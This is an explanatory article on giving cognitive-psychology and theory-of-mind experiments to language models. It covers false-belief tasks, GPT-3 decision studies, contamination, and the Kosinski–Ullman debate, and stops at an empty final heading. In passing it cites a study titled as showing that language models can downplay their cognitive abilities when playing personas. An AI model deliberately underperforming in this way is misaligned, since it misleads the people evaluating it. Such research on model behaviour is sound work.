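# Cognitive psychology and theory-of-mind experiments on language models

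## How psychology experiments are given to language models

Cognitive psychology is the study of how people perceive, remember, reason and decide. A language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Since 2022, researchers have given language models the experiments that psychologists use on people, to learn how the models reach their answers as well as how many they get right. Much of this work concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

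### Why researchers borrow from psychology

Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave two reasons for testing models another way. Models already outscored people on most standard benchmarks by then, so another high score added little information. A score also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they design tasks on which different ways of thinking lead to different answers.

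In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The right answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. Answers of 10 cents and 70 cents are equally wrong on a benchmark but very different to a psychologist, because 10 cents suggests that the person did the obvious subtraction and never checked it. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that some conditions of an experiment matter far more than others, because rival theories predict different results in them. A model can match people closely on average and still differ from them in those conditions.

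Binz and Schulz use Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, to illustrate the danger of only counting right answers. In 1904 sixteen leading academics signed a statement that the horse could solve mathematical problems at a human level. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions, including whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner, and found that Hans was reacting to small movements of the people watching. Setting more sums and marking the answers would not have revealed this, because the answers were right.

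### From experiment to prompt to data

The experimenter first turns the experiment into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A written story needs little change, but a picture test needs more. Shah and colleagues describe how other researchers rewrote Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one piece of a visual pattern is missing, as grids of digits. The translation has to keep the relations that make the original puzzle hard. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to try several equivalent wordings, because changing the answer labels from letters to numbers sometimes changes the result. Lin also recommends a fresh session for each run, since earlier messages in a conversation become part of the prompt.

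The model then continues the text or answers the question one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model that has written "The ball costs" gives "5" a probability of 0.6, "10" a probability of 0.3 and "15" a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which here is "5".

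This gives the experimenter three ways to record a response:

- Take one answer at temperature 0. This is cheap, but a model that leans 51 to 49 towards an answer looks the same as one that leans 99 to 1.
- Draw many answers at temperature 1 and count them. The share that say "5" estimates the completion probability, the probability that the model continues the text with that word. With 100 draws and a true value of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.05.
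- Read the completion probability directly, where the model's provider allows it. Psycholinguists often use its negative logarithm, called surprisal, and compare it with how long people take to read a word.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same answer twice. According to Lin, outputs can still vary because of rounding differences in the hardware, changes to the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model, so researchers should record the exact model version and date. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. The probability of the final word depends on that chain, so experimenters generally have to sample whole responses.

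When a model answers in free text, someone has to decide what counts as a pass. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, a 2024 study in which models played assigned personas, a human coder sorted replies to theory-of-mind questions into passes, failures, non-answers and "something else". A second coder checked 30% of the replies and agreed with the first in 95% of cases.

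Finally, researchers compare the model's answers with human data and, separately, with a correct or ideal answer. For their written puzzles, Binz and Schulz recorded whether GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, was right and whether its answer was one a person might plausibly give. An answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle is wrong but humanlike, while an answer of 70 cents is wrong in a way that suggests the model is doing something people do not do.

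### One participant or many?

A hundred people's answers to a question are evidence about people in general, but it is less clear what a hundred answers from one model are evidence of. Binz and Schulz raised this problem without resolving it, noting that GPT-3 is a single model but was trained to imitate text by many different people. In practice, they treated 3,200 simulated games as data from ten participants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) continues this practice, with 30 "simulated participants" per model.

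*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), by contrast, never counts repeated answers to one prompt as independent, because they share whatever is easy, hard or leading about that prompt. If a model gives twenty answers to each of ten stories, treating them as 200 independent observations doesn't change the average but can shrink the error bars by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of twenty. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to a reading experiment, where a person who reads 40 sentences still counts as one reader.

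*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) treats the choice of what to count as a participant as a matter of principle. Each participant in a human study is a new draw from a population, and a model has no obvious equivalent. The sensible unit probably depends on the claim. Repeated samples are enough for a claim about how one model answers one story, but a claim that the model can handle such stories in general needs many different stories, and a claim about language models needs many models.

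### Vignettes, generated tasks and contamination

The bat-and-ball puzzle is a vignette, a short written story or puzzle followed by a question. Vignettes are easy to give to a model, but the good ones are famous, so the model's training text may include them or close copies of them. This is called contamination. A contaminated model may give the right answer because the answer was in its training text. It may also reproduce the typical human mistake, because papers and textbooks report the mistakes along with the puzzles.

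*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports three signs of contamination in MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions: the questions appear online, accuracy drops when the wording changes, and models can reproduce memorized material. Web searches alone missed much of the contamination.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for prior exposure to four questionnaires about personality and values. They hid the key word of each questionnaire item and asked the model to fill it in. The average model succeeded 39% of the time and GPT-5 79%. The models also identified the trait each item measures almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of exposure, because a capable model could work out that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion without having seen it before. When the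 researchers asked for an item by its number alone, the average reply was no closer to the original than a generic definition of the trait would have been. Some of the newer models have clearly memorized some of the items, but the study did not set out to measure how much this changes their scores.

In procedurally generated tasks, a program produces the exact numbers and text for many trials. It might invent thousands of pairs of gambles, or run a game in which the model sees the result of each choice before making the next one. The model cannot have memorised these items because they are new. Having many trials also lets the experimenter fit statistical models to the choices and work out which strategy would produce them. Contamination is still possible, because published papers describe the standard games and the strategies that do well in them, and a model might recognise the kind of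 game even when the numbers are new.

Most tests of theory of mind are short stories, and a model may have seen the published ones in its training data. To address this, researchers can write new stories, as the psychologist Michal Kosinski did, or change the old ones so that the right answer changes, as Tomer Ullman did.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour.

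Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a person with a problem, such as trying to get bananas that were out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. The trainer left the room while she chose, to keep her from picking up the kind of cue that Hans had used.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the person wanted, but they took other explanations seriously. For example, she might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to examine such associative explanations for language models too. The concern is stronger for these models because developers train them to complete sequences.

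The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others noticed another gap in the chimpanzee experiment at the time. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain it with chocolate in a basket. If I know the chocolate is there and see you searching for food, I can predict that you will look in the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what you believe. Your beliefs only affect my prediction when they are wrong.

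Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a task for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it for a study of autistic children, and their version became the standard one. As Bloom and German describe it, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. The children are asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

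The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the chocolate is there. Children typically begin to pass this test at about age four. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), younger children consistently name the object's real location, in this case the box, rather than guessing at random.

The two common kinds of false-belief task are unexpected transfer, in which an object is moved while a character is away, and unexpected contents. In an unexpected contents task, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. After the child says sweets, the experimenter opens the tube to reveal a pencil, then asks what the child had thought was inside. A language model is usually given a written story that includes what a container holds, and has to say what a character who has seen only the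 misleading label believes is inside.

Both kinds of task require more than an understanding of belief. Bloom and German note that a child must follow two characters, remember both locations and grasp that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. They conclude that passing the task tells us something about a child's understanding of minds, but failing it may not.

### Why a true-belief control is needed

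Passing is informative only if no simpler rule gives the same answer. A respondent who assumes that the character is always wrong also says "basket" and passes. Researchers can test for this with a true-belief control, a near-copy of the story in which the character's belief is correct. Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate, so the right answer becomes "box". The table compares four ways of answering and includes a second control.

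| How the respondent answers | Sally is away during the move (correct: basket) | Sally watches the move (correct: box) | Sally watches the move, goes out and comes back (correct: box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the chocolate's real location | Box: wrong | Box: right | Box: right |
| Assumes Sally is always wrong | Basket: right | Basket: wrong | Basket: wrong |
| Assumes Sally is wrong unless she was there throughout | Basket: right | Box: right | Basket: wrong |
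| Works out what Sally believes | Basket: right | Box: right | Box: right |

The rule about being there throughout resembles the psychologist William Fabricius's account of how four- to six-year-olds reason. He argues that they have no real concept of belief and expect a person who has had a full view of events to succeed and anyone else to fail. His evidence is the odd but replicated finding that children begin to fail true-belief controls once they start passing false-belief tasks. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, acknowledge that this finding threatens the validity of the false-belief task. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a 2026 reply to Fabricius, defends the more usual view that the children do understand belief and the control question confuses them because it is so trivial. A failed control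 is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not by itself settle what the respondent was doing.

Control tests have already changed how one language model's result is interpreted. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several tests. One test uses stories about a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, released in 2023, scored higher than the people on this test. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know the fact. The model failed to distinguish these from neutral versions, so its high score seems to have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know.

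## Binz and Schulz's experiments on GPT-3

In 2022, Binz and Schulz tested Davinci, the largest of the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered. They began by giving it vignettes. Its answers looked good but were hard to interpret, so Binz and Schulz went on to four tasks with many trials each.

### Twelve classic problems

GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly. On the other six it made a mistake that people commonly make, so Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as humanlike. Where a problem offered only the correct answer and the usual human mistake, they added a third option so that the model could answer in a way that people do not.

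In the Linda problem, participants read about a woman who is outspoken, bright and politically active, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. "Bank teller" must be at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People tend to choose the more detailed description, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 also gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and to the two other puzzles from the same test.

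GPT-3 did better than most people on two problems, one of which was the cab problem. In the usual version, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Many people answer that the cab was 80% likely to be blue, which ignores how rare blue cabs are. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green cabs for blue ones, so the right answer is 12 out of 29, or about 41%. GPT-3 got this approximately right.

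In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The participant chooses which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The correct choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. GPT-3 chose A and 7. Binz and Schulz counted this as humanlike only because their definition of a humanlike answer included every correct answer.

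GPT-3 had probably met many of these problems in its training text, and small changes were enough to break its answers:

- When the cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. In both orders it named A and whichever card came last, though two prompts are too few to show that it was following that rule.
- When the question was how likely it was that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, although all the cabs in the problem are green or blue.
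- When the puzzle stated that "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. A person reading quickly might also miss the repeated word, so this is weaker evidence than the other two.

### Choosing between gambles

For the first of the longer tasks, Binz and Schulz took more than 13,000 choices between two gambles from a published dataset. They measured performance by regret, the average payout of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. If one gamble pays $50 on average and the other $40, choosing the second gives a regret of $10. Davinci did better than chance but not quite as well as people. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance.

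Binz and Schulz then looked for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. In each test, they used a pair of problems to check whether GPT-3's preference shifted between them as people's do. For these tests, they set the temperature to 1 and compared choice probabilities.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Did GPT-3 show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | Prefer a guaranteed outcome even if it is worth slightly less on average | Yes |
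| Framing effect | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | Yes |
| Overweighting | Treat the step from 1% to 2% as more important than the step from 41% to 42% | Yes |
| Reflection effect | Avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses | No |
| Isolation effect | Change preference when the same choice is split into stages | No |
| Magnitude perception | Treat the step from $10 to $20 as more important than the step from $110 to $120 | No |

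GPT-3 showed three of the six biases, a result that is hard to interpret. The pairs follow Kahneman and Tversky's original analysis, which is among the most famous work in psychology, so GPT-3 may have learned some of these preferences from text about the biases. But if it were only repeating textbooks, it would presumably have shown the reflection effect too.

### The horizon task

In the horizon task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay varying amounts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices. In some games the player uses each machine twice, and in others one machine three times and the other once. The player then has either one or six free choices and knows how many.

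With six choices left, it can be worth trying the less familiar machine because the player can use what they learn in later choices, which isn't possible with only one choice left. People pick the less familiar option more often when more choices remain, which psychologists call directed exploration. They also choose more erratically when more choices remain, which is called random exploration.

GPT-3's average regret was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people, which would count as better than human on a benchmark. But people improved more over a long game and finished with slightly lower regret than GPT-3, although the difference at the end was not statistically significant.

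To test for directed exploration, Binz and Schulz analysed the first free choice in games where the player had seen one machine only once. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the player chose the less familiar machine. The factors were the difference between the machines' average payouts so far, the number of free choices remaining, and the interaction between them. Including the payouts matters, since a player might choose the less familiar machine just because it had paid well.

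A player who explores in a directed way should have a positive coefficient for the number of remaining choices. GPT-3's coefficient was −0.15, with a standard error of 0.27, so there was no sign of directed exploration. In a similar analysis of the games with equal information, GPT-3 sometimes chose the machine that had paid less, but it did not do this more often when more choices remained. Binz and Schulz call this a rudimentary form of random exploration, though the word "random" doesn't fit well because they ran the model at temperature 0.

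Binz and Schulz also repeated the task with twelve different wordings, and GPT-3 had lower regret than people in eleven of them. However, replacing the casino with a story about investment funds made the model risk-averse, and it preferred the option it had seen more often. They suggest that this could be a sensible response to the higher stakes of investing. But they report the effect for options labelled F and J and not for options labelled 1 and 2, a difference that higher stakes would not explain.

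### The two-step task

In the two-step task, a player chooses between two spaceships, one bound for planet X and the other for planet Y. Each ship reaches its intended planet with probability 0.7 and the other planet with probability 0.3. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. The aliens' chances of giving treasure change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

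The task separates two kinds of learning. Suppose a player takes ship X, lands on planet Y by the rare route and gets treasure. Suppose also that the player starts by valuing everything at 0.5 and moves an estimate one fifth of the way towards each new result, where treasure counts as 1.

A model-free learner repeats actions that led to reward. The value of ship X rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, while that of ship Y stays at 0.5, so the learner takes ship X again.

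A model-based learner uses knowledge of where the ships go. The treasure was on planet Y, so the value of planet Y rises to 0.6 and planet X stays at 0.5. The learner then works out what each ship is worth:

- Ship X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- Ship Y: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The learner switches to ship Y, even though ship X has just led to treasure. Only the rare routes distinguish the two kinds of learner:

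| What happened on the last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, treasure | More likely to repeat the ship | More likely to repeat the ship |
| Common route, junk | Less likely to repeat the ship | Less likely to repeat the ship |
| Rare route, treasure | More likely to repeat the ship | Less likely to repeat the ship |
| Rare route, junk | Less likely to repeat the ship | More likely to repeat the ship |

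People's choices mix the two patterns. GPT-3 played 200 games of 20 rounds and followed the model-based pattern. When a ship had taken the rare route, GPT-3 became less likely to choose it again if it had found treasure and more likely to if it had found junk. The treasure result also held when Binz and Schulz replaced the spaceships with a magic carpet. The junk result was weaker and no longer significant with the new story.

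Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach, but a simpler rule would produce the same pattern. A player could take the ship bound for the planet that last gave treasure and avoid the one bound for the planet that last gave junk. The player would need to know where the ships are meant to go, but not to learn any probabilities or calculate what each ship is worth.

### Seeing and doing

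The last task tested whether GPT-3 distinguishes observing something from making it happen. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings rain. Seeing a low reading is therefore a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand is not.

Binz and Schulz described substances found in wine casks, gave GPT-3 20 observations of three of them, A, B and C, and asked it to predict how many of 20 new casks would contain C. In one condition, they told it that A causes both B and C, as air pressure affects both the barometer and the rain. Observing B should then make C more likely, while adding B by hand should make no difference to C. In the other condition, they told it that B causes A and A causes C. Observing B and adding it should then have the same effect, because B leads to C through A in both cases.

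GPT-3 did fairly well in the common-cause condition. It predicted more C after observing B, and its predictions about adding or removing B were correct. Its one mistake was not predicting less C after observing that B was absent. People give different answers in the chain condition, but GPT-3 gave the same predictions, which were wrong there. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 had not used the causal information they gave it and that its success in the common-cause condition was probably an accident. Without the chain condition, they could easily have credited the model with causal reasoning.

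### Does passive training explain the failures?

In their commentary *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) welcomed Binz and Schulz's paper as an admirable first step towards showing that psychological methods are useful for studying language models. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, pointed out that contamination could account for GPT-3's humanlike biases, as Binz and Schulz had acknowledged. This explanation applies most clearly to the vignettes. It fits the two-step results less well, because the model had to respond to a new sequence of rewards in each game.

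Binz and Schulz argue that GPT-3 failed to explore or reason about causes because it learned by predicting the next word of text it had no part in choosing, whereas people learn by asking questions and acting on the world. They recommend letting models interact with the world.

This explanation is not very convincing for the causal task. It might be hard to discover what causes what from passive data, but the researchers had stated the causal structure in the prompt, and GPT-3 failed to use it.

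Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on exploration in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict human choices, using transcripts of 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. When it played the horizon task itself, it showed about as much directed exploration as people.

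Centaur learned directed exploration without ever playing the game during training, so passive learning does not rule it out. But its training transcripts included people playing the horizon task, and ordinary text may contain too little of this behaviour to learn from. How a model receives its past results also matters. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 explored well in slot-machine games only with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of the game so far, neither of which GPT-3 had.

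### What newer models do

The intuitive errors were the first to disappear in later models. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) tested ten generations of OpenAI models on problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Up to GPT-3, larger models made more of these human mistakes. The ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning.

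Some human biases persist as models improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced models give more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Training can reward the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but preferring a safe $50 is neither correct nor incorrect.

The pattern of high scores without exploration lasted longer. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 models seven experiments, including the horizon and two-step tasks. Most of the well-known models they examined in detail outscored people on the horizon task, but almost none explored as people do. In the two-step task, GPT-4 was more model-based than people. In a game where each pump earns money but may burst a balloon, models tended either to take no risks or to keep pumping every time.

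Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found something similar in newer models that could choose their own goals. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe. After 144 turns, there is a surprise test on all six. A player who finds one recipe and keeps making it will succeed on most turns but do badly on the test.

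The 175 human players succeeded on 40% of turns and scored 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, but their performance dropped sharply in the test. They preferred easy potions and kept returning to the same one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, learned nearly all the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, and so did Centaur, despite its training on human choices. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step improved its scores but barely changed which potions it chose.

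Researchers disagree about whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it more or less like people. In CogBench, models trained on human ratings of their answers were on average 11.7% closer to human behaviour than models without this training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from 208,021 participants. They gave each model the record of a person's session and measured how much probability it assigned to the person's next response. Assistant models predicted these responses less well than the base models they were built from. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

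The newer result is probably the better guide, because it compares each assistant with its own base model, while the CogBench average compares groups of models that also differ in size and developer. The two studies also measure different things. A model can take about as much risk as the average person and still be bad at predicting what a particular person will do next.

Cao and colleagues point out that predicting people's responses also has a weakness, because the model always sees the person's past choices and its own choices never affect later rounds. They built interactive versions of 25 psychological tasks and tried several ways of giving models a memory of earlier rounds. Memory made the models' behaviour fit human patterns better, but mainly because their choices became more predictable rather than more humanlike.

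*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 50 models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. For each experiment, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in people's average answers each model's average answers explained. The best model explained 59% of the variation on written experiments, while one group of people's answers explained 93% of the variation in another group's. Larger models did better, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding.

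The results do not support the idea that the gap exists because the models are better at the tasks than people. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and people 79%, which is not a significant difference. Contamination doesn't seem to explain the results either. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its answers were not significantly closer to people's when its guess was closer to the right title. In all 258 experiments, participants respond to a fixed situation, so the set leaves out tasks like the horizon and two-step tasks, in which each choice affects what the player learns next.

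## Kosinski's false-belief tests and Ullman's altered stories

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave nine language models 40 false-belief tasks. The best model, GPT-3.5, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had released as davinci-003 in November 2022. It solved 93% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-old children. The preprint came out in February 2023, and debate about it began the same month.

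### The first version of the study

Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new unexpected contents tasks and 20 new unexpected transfer tasks, so the models could not have seen these exact stories before. In one unexpected contents task, a bag is filled with popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but reads the label.

Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete three sentences, resetting it each time. The first tested whether it had followed the story, and it correctly answered that Sam opens the bag and finds popcorn. The second began "She believes that the bag is full of", and the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Kosinski worried that mentioning a belief might hint that the belief was false, so the third was indirect. It said that Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating, and the model gave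 "chocolate" a probability of 82% as the next word.

Each story also had a reversed version, with the contents and the label swapped. A model counted as solving a task only if it got all six answers right. GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%, and the smaller models solved almost none.

The comparison with children is less solid than it sounds, because the matching age depends heavily on which data about children one uses. In February, Kosinski matched the score of 70% to seven-year-olds. In his March 2023 version, he matched the same model with the same score to six-year-olds. GPT-3.5, now at 90%, dropped from the level of nine-year-olds to that of seven-year-olds.

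Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language, since text is full of characters who believe different things. To check that GPT-3.5 was not just responding to how often each word appeared in a story, he shuffled the words of the popcorn and cat stories 10,000 times each. The model gave the right pattern of three answers for only 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing between two words for each answer.

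That rules out word counts as an explanation, but the 40 tasks had no true-belief controls, so a model could still have passed by always expecting the character to be wrong. Kosinski had some evidence against this from one story, in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box. When John watched the move, the model's probability that he would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%.

Maarten Sap and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3.5. According to *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, the GPT-3 models in that study scored at most 60% on a false-belief test, while people scored 90% to 100%.

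### Ullman's eight changes

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made four changes each to the popcorn story and the cat story. In the original cat story, John puts the cat in the basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to the box and leaves for work, and then John comes home. Ullman kept Kosinski's method and tested GPT-3.5, reasoning that if the best model failed, weaker ones would too.

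After each change, the character no longer has a reason to hold the original false belief. The table gives the probability of the old answer, which is now wrong. The indirect question is either what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

| Change | Old answer | Asked about the belief | Asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
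| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and Sam believes the friend | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | Basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Basket | 97% | 94% |
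| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% | 54% |

The old answer was still more likely in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the indirect question about the transparent bag, where "popcorn" was more likely, at 58%. Ullman had first reported a failure there too, but later traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" more likely, at 53%.

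So a typo moved the probability by 17 percentage points, more than enough to reverse a close result like the 54% to 43% for where Mark will look. A typo is a much less plausible explanation for the answers about belief, which were all at 87% or above.

Some of the changes also make better tests than others. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, the model has no obvious reason to choose "popcorn" over "chocolate". In the phone-call story, Ullman kept the sentence saying John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which fits awkwardly with the call. The story in which Sam writes the label has neither problem.

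Ullman uses an analogy to argue that eight failures matter even alongside 37 solved tasks. A machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but fails completely on 213 × 261 still has an average above 99%. Nobody should conclude from that average that it has learned to multiply. Someone who knows a general method can apply it to larger numbers, so the failure suggests that the machine had memorised the easy answers.

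The multiplication analogy is partly right, because failing one well-chosen control can tell us more than many passes. But we know that the usual method of multiplication works for 213 × 261, whereas Ullman assumed, without testing people, that anyone with a theory of mind would pass the altered stories.

Ullman deliberately did not provide a large set of altered stories or a program for generating them. A developer could train a model on such a set, and the model might then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned.

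### Kosinski's stricter test

Kosinski revised the tasks in response to reviewers and added true-belief controls. PNAS published the new study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, in 2024. It again has 40 tasks, but each now consists of eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and the reversed versions of all four. Each scenario has one question about what is actually true and one about what the character believes. A model has to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve a task.

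Someone guessing between two answers would get all 16 right once in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) tries. Simple rules also fail. The table shows how two of them do on the belief question in the popcorn task.

| Scenario | Correct answer | Always repeat the label | Always name the real contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the label without looking inside | Chocolate | Right | Wrong |
| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | Wrong | Right |
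| The label is correct | Popcorn | Right | Right |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and Sam believes it | Popcorn | Wrong | Right |

The reversed versions double these counts, so always repeating the label gives right answers to four of the eight belief questions. Always naming the real contents gives right answers to six of them, and to all eight questions about the bag's contents. A model with no notion of belief could therefore get 14 of the 16 answers right, so it matters that Kosinski required all 16.

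In one control for the cat story, John watches the cat being moved, then leaves and comes back. A model fails this control if it predicts a false belief for anyone who was away at any point.

A more elaborate rule could still pass the popcorn task by naming the real contents if the story says that Sam looked inside or believed someone, and otherwise repeating the label. Every contents task has the same three kinds of control, so a few such cues would work on many of them, but this rule would fail on Ullman's version with a transparent bag.

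The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, with 90% on the contents tasks and 60% on the transfer tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Its score had fallen from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75% over both steps.

GPT-3.5 had gone from the level of nine-year-olds to below that of three-year-olds. According to the preprint's change log, performance dropped but the conclusions remained the same. Keeping the conclusions is reasonable for GPT-4, but not for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original headline.

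Kosinski now judged GPT-4's performance to be on par with that of six-year-olds, based on an analysis of 178 studies of children. Those children had not taken his 16-question test, which is stricter than the usual one. Children of about that age often fail true-belief controls, so it is hard to say how they would score on his test.

### Kosinski's answer to Ullman

One of Kosinski's three points in reply was that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight scenarios that the model failed, which doesn't show how often it would fail in general. This is correct, and Kosinski's controls were a better way to find out. But their results supported Ullman's view of GPT-3.5, because it failed the controls for most of the tasks it had seemed to solve.

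Kosinski also argued that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as seeing only white swans cannot prove that there are no black ones. That is logically true, but Ullman didn't need such a proof. The original claim relied on models passing the standard stories, and the altered stories weakened that evidence.

The third point was that failing on transparent containers might only show that the model does not understand transparency. Kosinski compares this to a child who fails an intelligence test question because they don't know what a regatta is. The objection is fair for two of the eight changes, and one could check it by asking the model whether Sam can see the popcorn. But it does not explain why GPT-3.5 expected Sam to be fooled by a label she had written herself.

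### Testing people on the altered stories

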